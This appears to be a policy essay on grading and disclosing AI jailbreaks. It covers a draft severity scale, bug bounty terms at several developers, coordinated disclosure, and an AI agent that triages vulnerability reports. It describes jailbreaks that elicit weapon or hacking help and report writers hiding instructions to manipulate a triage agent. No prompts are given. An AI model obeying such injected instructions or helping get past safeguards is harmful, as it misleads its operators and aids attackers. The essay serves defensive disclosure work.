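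Outside testers have complained about something similar for longer. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by FAR.AI head Gleave and his co-authors, says that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update safeguards. A published scale could improve the tester's position even if the developers wrote it. A tester who thinks a jailbreak is worse than the developer admits can now ask which axis they disagree about and run the same request on other models to check the score for capability gain.

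Others in the industry have since taken up the idea. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum was proposing a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope, and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria closely resemble the first three axes of CJS.

The Forum had also written about the baselining challenge. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page. The proposal therefore brings in OpenAI and Meta, which Anthropic had not named as partners in June. It is also a change of subject for the Forum, whose earlier papers were mostly about whole models. According to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has published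 a policy that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk and sets thresholds for extra safeguards. Unlike those thresholds, which apply to a model before release, a jailbreak scale applies to each new finding after release.

Forum members don't have to use the scale. Its success as a common scale will depend on whether companies publish levels for jailbreaks of their own models, including embarrassing ones, and whether different companies give the same technique the same level.

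Resilient Cyber would prefer an existing standards group to take over the scale, and considers OWASP the most natural choice because it already runs AIVSS. The newsletter's author is a founding member of AIVSS and admits to being biased. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, along with NIST, the NSA and CISA, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence without removing it. The move would at least lower the risk of several incompatible scales, which security teams had to deal with before CVSS.

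Other proposals differ on the government's role. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan by the three companies for their own standards body, without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a 2026 policy proposal, would instead have US agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. It bases this approach on the categories the government already uses for nuclear sites and biological laboratories, and gives the agencies six months to publish. The levels would apply to models, so someone would still have to grade the jailbreaks.

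### Biological and chemical weapons

CJS has no level for a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. The closest equivalent comes from 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* defines a severity score from 0 to 10, called JEF, and separate tests for particular kinds of forbidden answer. The anthrax test checks an answer for technical details of weapon production, weighting some more heavily than others. 0DIN accepts an answer for a bounty only if it scores at least 70%.

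The first version of JEF had four tests: making crystal meth, making nerve agents, reproducing text from Harry Potter, and censoring the history of Tiananmen Square. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion Giving Back to the AI Safety Community* explains that a year of reports showed attackers using the same technique on one forbidden subject after another, so 0DIN expanded the tests to seven, including fentanyl and anthrax. This supports Anthropic's decision to score breadth separately, because a jailbreak reported for producing an illegal drug recipe may work just as well for a weapon.

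JEF's content tests are quick and consistent, which a bounty program needs. But a high score shows only that an answer contains the right sort of detail. How much capability an attacker gains depends on whether the details would work together and whether the attacker could have found them in a library, and the score doesn't establish either.

Other organizations measure a model's safeguards instead of the jailbreak. For 54 models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons, that chance is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be about 69% for the first model and 25% for the second. These figures help a customer compare models, but a triager can't use them to decide how urgent a single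 new jailbreak is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) is about when a model's abilities call for more scrutiny, so it doesn't help rate a single jailbreak either.

The four axes could in principle apply to biology and chemistry, but capability gain would be much harder to score. To score a software exploit, an assessor can run it on a spare computer and give the same request to eight other models in an afternoon. Nobody can responsibly test instructions for a pathogen that way, so the score would depend on experts' opinions.

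A moving baseline would also be more dangerous for weapons than for software flaws. When several models can find a software flaw, defenders can use them to find and repair it. There is no equivalent repair if several models can explain how to make a nerve agent, so the next jailbreak that reveals this could score 0 and still be dangerous. A scale for weapons should probably use a fixed baseline, such as what a determined person could learn without any AI.

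### Kaner's steps and the four axes

Kaner developed his six steps to get bugs fixed, and Anthropic designed CJS to rate findings that someone has already investigated. But both involve asking how bad a problem can get and how many people could run into it.

| Kaner's step | Nearest part of CJS | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize | Capability gain | CJS scores the worst result someone has found, but doesn't require anyone to look for a worse one |
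| Generalize | Breadth of capability gain | CJS counts kinds of attack, while Kaner also counts affected machines and other programs with the same fault |
| Externalize | Ease of weaponization and discoverability | CJS asks who could carry out an attack, while Kaner asks who would suffer from the fault |

The difference over maximizing has the largest practical effect. Weaker models could match what Fable did for Amazon's researchers, so an assessor could score that finding 0 for capability gain, stop, and record CJS-0, even though nobody had published the harder test that thezvi proposed. The stop rule would be safer if assessors could use it only after someone had tried the technique on difficult tasks and recorded the results.

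The scale also needs to account for whether a jailbreak works on other models. If a jailbreak works on five companies' models and one company fixes it, attackers can still use the other four, so all five companies need to know. CJS as drafted gives such a jailbreak no extra points for breadth. The jailbreak may also lose points for capability gain if assessors count the other four jailbroken models as tools the attacker already has.

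CJS takes little account of an attack's victims. The top score for capability gain requires severe consequences, but no axis measures how many people an attack would affect or what they would lose. A jailbreak that helps people break into hospitals could get the same score on every axis as one that helps them break into online shops. An assessor could raise the level for the hospital jailbreak, but would need the kind of evidence Kaner's students look for when they externalize a bug, such as how many hospitals use the software.

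The rest of Kaner's method has no counterpart in CJS. The scale doesn't record the number of attempts and successes separately, so an assessor has to factor the failure rate into two of the axes, and readers can't recover it from the scores. It also has no measure of confidence, so a level based on one transcript looks the same as one based on 500. The people who write the report have to keep its tone neutral themselves.

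Isolating is missing too, although it can change the score. Suppose a tester submits a jailbreak that takes twelve carefully written messages. An assessor will give it a low score for ease of weaponization. If the tester had removed the messages one at a time and found that the last one worked alone, the same jailbreak would have scored near the top.

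## Who may report a jailbreak, who grades it and who hears about it

A tester inside a company who thinks a jailbreak deserves a higher severity level can argue for it at the next triage meeting. Someone outside the company can't attend that meeting, and after sending in a report she may never learn who read it, what level it got or whether anyone fixed the problem. People who found flaws in ordinary software were once in the same position, and the software industry took many years to work out better terms for them.

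### Coordinated disclosure in software

In coordinated disclosure, an outsider who finds a security flaw tells the company privately and keeps quiet for an agreed period, called an embargo, while the company prepares a fix. She can publish once the embargo ends. This is a compromise between telling only the company, which may then do nothing, and publishing at once, which would alert attackers before anyone has a fix.

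Many flaws affect several companies' products, so somebody has to tell every affected company. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute, has collected reports, arranged fixes among the affected companies and published advisories once the fixes are out. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, think AI developers should copy this system. They value it because no single company owns a flaw or can suppress a finding indefinitely. Under the older norms, embargoes lasted a few months, and the finder could still tell other affected parties privately.

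In a bug bounty, a company lists the kinds of flaw it wants to hear about and pays for valid reports. Google offers up to $1.5 million for one type of attack on its Pixel phones, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. OpenAI raised its top bug bounty reward to $172,000 in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). But the company both writes the list and judges the reports, and it can require participants to stay silent.

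### What each company accepts

AI developers mostly leave jailbreaks out of their public bounties. OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It covers prompt injections that hijack someone else's AI agent and make it leak data or do harm, but only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. The program excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy.

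The 50% rule saves triagers time but excludes some dangerous attacks. An injection that works one time in five, sent to 1,000 people, would succeed against about 200 of them. An attack that qualifies can also fail the test by chance. If it works 55% of the time, a triager who tries it ten times has about a one-in-four chance of seeing fewer than five successes.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 forum post, also considers the rule far too strict. It notes that OpenAI's detailed rules allow less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the finder can show that the result wasn't a fluke. At the time of the post, OpenAI had rewarded six reports, and recent payments averaged $250, the minimum. The most likely explanation, according to the post, is that few serious flaws were left to find. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI doesn't publish what it rejected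 or why.

Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its paid public bounty, under rules dated May 7, 2026, and asks people to report them by email instead. Some of its other rules resemble Kaner's. Each report should normally cover one flaw and include steps that someone else can follow to reproduce it, and a report that leads only to a change in the documentation can earn $100. On the same day, Anthropic closed an older, separate reporting program. Under that program's terms, Anthropic (2026) had encouraged people who found a flaw to report it separately to every AI company affected, which the new rules permit but don't encourage.

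Google started an AI bounty in October 2025 that excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It does pay for some of the damage an injection can do, and the top standard reward goes to attacks that change a victim's account or data. Exceptional reports can earn up to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. In earlier criteria, Google (2023) also excluded harm already possible with other tools, such as finding a flaw in open-source software that public scanners could find. CJS scores capability gain by much the same comparison.

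The table shows the three programs that accept jailbreaks on published terms.

| Program | What it accepts | Who may submit | Payment | May the finder publish? | Public grading rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks | Approved applicants | $50,000 | No, everything is under a confidentiality agreement | Only the pass condition |
| Anthropic's universal jailbreak bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks | Approved or invited applicants | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | No |
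| Anthropic's Fable 5 channel | Cyber jailbreaks | Anyone | None | Yes, once the finder and Anthropic agree on timing | A draft of CJS |

OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent in July and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the previous round, in which a winner needed one prompt that got answers to all five questions in a new conversation without triggering the moderation system. Applicants could see what they had to do, but not how complete an answer had to be.

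Anthropic has run bounties of this kind since 2024. Its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* said the company planned to open the program more broadly after an invitation-only start, but two years later finders still needed approval. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the Fable 5 channel is open because of outside pressure, since Anthropic created it after the government forced the model offline. They may be right, because help with biological weapons is at least as dangerous as help with hacking. But there is also more reason for caution with biology, because nobody can fix the human body the way a programmer fixes a software flaw.

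Other companies offer finders less. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, takes jailbreak reports by email, outside its paid bounty. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak and redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Meta excludes jailbreaks from its program, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Microsoft decides whether reports of harmful content are in scope but doesn't rate their severity.

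A finder can also report a jailbreak to a third party such as 0DIN, which lists jailbreak bounties for models from many companies, including Google and Meta. For several models, 0DIN doesn't accept jailbreaks about illegal drugs.

### Google's reason for leaving jailbreaks out

Google says that it created its bounty to encourage direct reports of security and abuse problems, and that content problems need long-term work by people from several disciplines. It wants users to report content problems through the product, where the report can include the model, the context and other technical details that a finder might leave out.

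Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting options. A user can click "thumbs down" and mark an answer as unsafe, or fill in a form about unlawful content. The two researchers got no acknowledgement of their thumbs-down report and no way to track it, and Google warns on the form that it may take no action. Both options are for reporting a single bad answer, so someone who follows Kaner's advice to generalize and finds a technique that works on hundreds of questions has nowhere to describe it.

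They also dispute that fixes take so long, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Fable 5 case supports them, since Anthropic had a classifier for the reported technique within three weeks. Google is right that no single fix will stop jailbreaks in general, but it pays for individual flaws in Chrome even though no single fix will stop those either.

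### The developer as judge

Barton-Cooper and Gleave mainly object that developers grade the flaws in their own models, usually by rules that outsiders can't see. The same jailbreak may get the top severity level at one company and hardly any attention at another. Developers like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, so it is embarrassing to admit that someone found a universal jailbreak. In June 2026 a researcher publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic replied within days that the demonstration did not bypass its classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging its own product.

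The risk of lawsuits may give developers another reason to stay quiet. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that companies might avoid documenting their models' risks because the records could later help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that developers have a perverse incentive to leave reports unanswered. They cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill limiting liability as evidence that developers worry about it, though OpenAI later retreated from that position. This evidence doesn't show that any company ignored a jailbreak report for legal reasons. Barton-Cooper's report may also have gone unanswered because the team was overworked.

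Their evidence of deliberate undergrading is mostly incentives and their own experience of reporting jailbreaks. Finders are biased too, because a higher severity brings them more money and attention, and companies that run ordinary bounties often see inflated scores. Neither the finder, who is inclined to exaggerate, nor the developer, who is inclined to minimize, should decide the final rating. An independent expert could measure both biases by regrading a random sample of past reports without seeing either side's rating.

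Finders also take a legal risk. Trying to get harmful answers out of a model breaks most developers' terms of use. Bounty programs usually include a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue people who test in good faith, but it may not protect someone looking for jailbreaks if the program excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic's promise covers research done under its policy, and the company alone decides whether a finder acted in good faith.

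### Why developers want secrecy

Publishing a working jailbreak is risky because anyone who reads it can use it until the developer blocks it, and the answers it produces may themselves be dangerous. Anthropic says in its public bounty rules that it wants to coordinate the timing of publication to protect its services, customers and other people. According to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), Anthropic restricted its classifier bounty to a small group so that it could answer submissions promptly.

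The exact prompt used in a jailbreak may also have to stay secret for years, longer than the details of an ordinary software flaw. Once a company has fixed a software flaw and customers have installed the fix, publishing the details does little further harm. But a jailbreak may still work occasionally after the fix, or work on another company's model that hasn't been fixed.

These reasons don't justify hiding that the jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the developer took to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic cover all three, and that Anthropic's applies even to problems the company has fixed. They also find it unclear whether a participant whose jailbreak works on five companies' models may tell the other four. If she may not, the agreement protects one company but leaves everyone who uses the others' models at greater risk.

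Strict terms can also drive finders away. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, doubts that anyone should sign such an agreement to tell a company what is wrong with it, especially when payment is uncertain. Some finders publish their jailbreaks on social media instead, with no embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep prompts and harmful answers confidential but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed period. They would also let finders inform governments and other affected developers at any time.

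### Appeals and a clearinghouse

They also want each developer to publish grading rules detailed enough for an expert to apply. A finder who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and it would have to count each such case in published statistics. It would still decide what to fix. The appeal resembles the review meeting at which Kaner, Falk and Nguyen let technical support and others challenge a deferral.

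For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse. It would check submitters' identities, grade each jailbreak by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo, finders could publish with credit and collect a developer-funded reward. The clearinghouse would publish how often each model was jailbroken, how severely, and how long fixes took.

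A finder would then need to write only one report, and officials would hear about serious jailbreaks from people who had tested them. But the clearinghouse would store a large collection of working jailbreaks, which criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal. It would also need a rule for ending an embargo when one developer had a fix, another had blocked 90% of attempts and a third hadn't replied. And if developers paid for it, they could threaten to leave when they disliked its grades.

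Parts of such a system already exist. FLARE-AI, the reporting form that Longpre and colleagues designed, is also an open-source tool that sends reports directly into CERT/CC's process. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other universities released it in July 2026. The tool is at an early stage, and a developer can still ignore the reports it delivers.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also take part in an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, which the Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025. The Forum published a progress update in February 2026 and a briefing on incident reporting and response in May. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it. Sharing could get a jailbreak fixed at several companies at once, but it doesn't give the finder a second opinion on the jailbreak's severity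 or reach developers outside the Forum.

### Too many reports

Opening a channel to everyone creates the opposite problem of too many reports. Elastic, a company that makes search and security software, takes bug reports through HackerOne, which runs bounties for many companies. Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, and blames AI for making them nearly effortless to write. Its *Agents vs. agents* says a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. At that rate, the six months' reports would take 700 to 1,400 hours, roughly one person working full-time for that period, and most of the time goes on reports the company ends up closing.

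Elastic therefore built an AI agent to do the first round of triage for about $2 a report. HackerOne's own AI filters the reports, and Elastic's agent then works through eight stages. In the most important stage, it assesses who would realistically carry out the attack and whether they already have the access it would give them. A second agent scores the flaw before seeing the first agent's score, then looks for mistakes. If the first agent recommends reproducing the flaw, the system tries to do so on a temporary computer that shuts down after 30 minutes. A person makes the final decision on every report.

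The agent agreed with the human decision on 85% of 764 old reports. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some agreement would occur by chance. If people and the agent each rejected 70% of those reports, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.64. Elastic had also tuned the agent's rules on its whole archive, which probably included those reports. Elastic says performance on new reports is what matters, but it has not yet published figures for that.

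During tuning on a sample of 300 reports, the agent's precision rose from 52% to 68%. Precision is the share of reports the agent accepted that people had also accepted, so almost a third of its acceptances were still false alarms. Some came from mistaking features for flaws. For example, many reports describe it as an attack when Elastic's products fetch data from other computers, which they are supposed to do. The agent accepted too many reports of some kinds and rejected too many of others, including real cases of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run the attacker's code. Some of these weaknesses emerged only when Elastic ran the agent on the full archive.

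People and AI most often made wrong decisions because they accepted the finder's own description of the problem. Early versions of the agent repeated a report's language without checking it in over 30% of cases, and tended to assess a flaw as critical if the finder called it critical. Elastic now makes both agents check for this error. It also gives them the share of past reports of each type that proved valid, which improved accuracy more than any other change. However, this means that a finder with a real flaw of a type that rarely proves valid will need stronger evidence than other finders.

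Some finders may try to manipulate the agent by hiding instructions in a report, such as an order to raise the severity. Elastic assumes this will sometimes work and doesn't let the agent contact finders or open a repair request. The human reviewer is a sensible protection, but she starts from the agent's written assessment, and a confident assessment may influence her as a finder's severity rating influenced the agent.

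### When good writing costs nothing

A clear report used to be some evidence that a bug was real, because a person who had removed the unnecessary steps and tried other configurations had usually seen the bug. An AI model can now write a clear report with numbered steps in seconds for a bug that doesn't exist.

Suppose that 30% of reports describe real bugs, and that 60% of those are well written, compared with 10% of the rest. A well-written report then has a 72% chance of being real (0.18/0.25). If AI makes every report well written, that chance drops to 30%, and the triager can no longer use writing quality to help identify real bugs, even though the reports are easier to read.

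Companies have responded by asking for proof rather than long explanations. Google told Chrome's bug finders that AI had made long, detailed reports easy to write, and that the best report is now a short one with a reproducer, which is a file or program that triggers the bug. Google's own tools can explain the bug and suggest a repair. According to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), Google also requires stronger proof for its open-source software bounty because many AI-written reports invented ways of triggering a flaw. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical. The Internet Bug Bounty program stopped taking new reports for a time because it couldn't keep up.

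This is hard on a finder who has seen a real failure but can't trigger it again. Bach was willing to read ten such reports to find one major problem, which was reasonable when each took a tester an hour to write. If people can submit thousands of invented failures without effort, far fewer than one in ten will be real, and a company can't investigate them all.

For jailbreaks, the equivalent of a reproducer is the exact prompt with the number of attempts and successes. A developer can run the prompt automatically, which should make many reports easier to handle, but someone still has to judge the answers. If 1,000 people each submit a prompt that doesn't work and the developer tries every one 20 times on five questions, it must grade 100,000 answers. If an automated grader wrongly flags 1% of them, a biologist would have to review 1,000 harmless answers.
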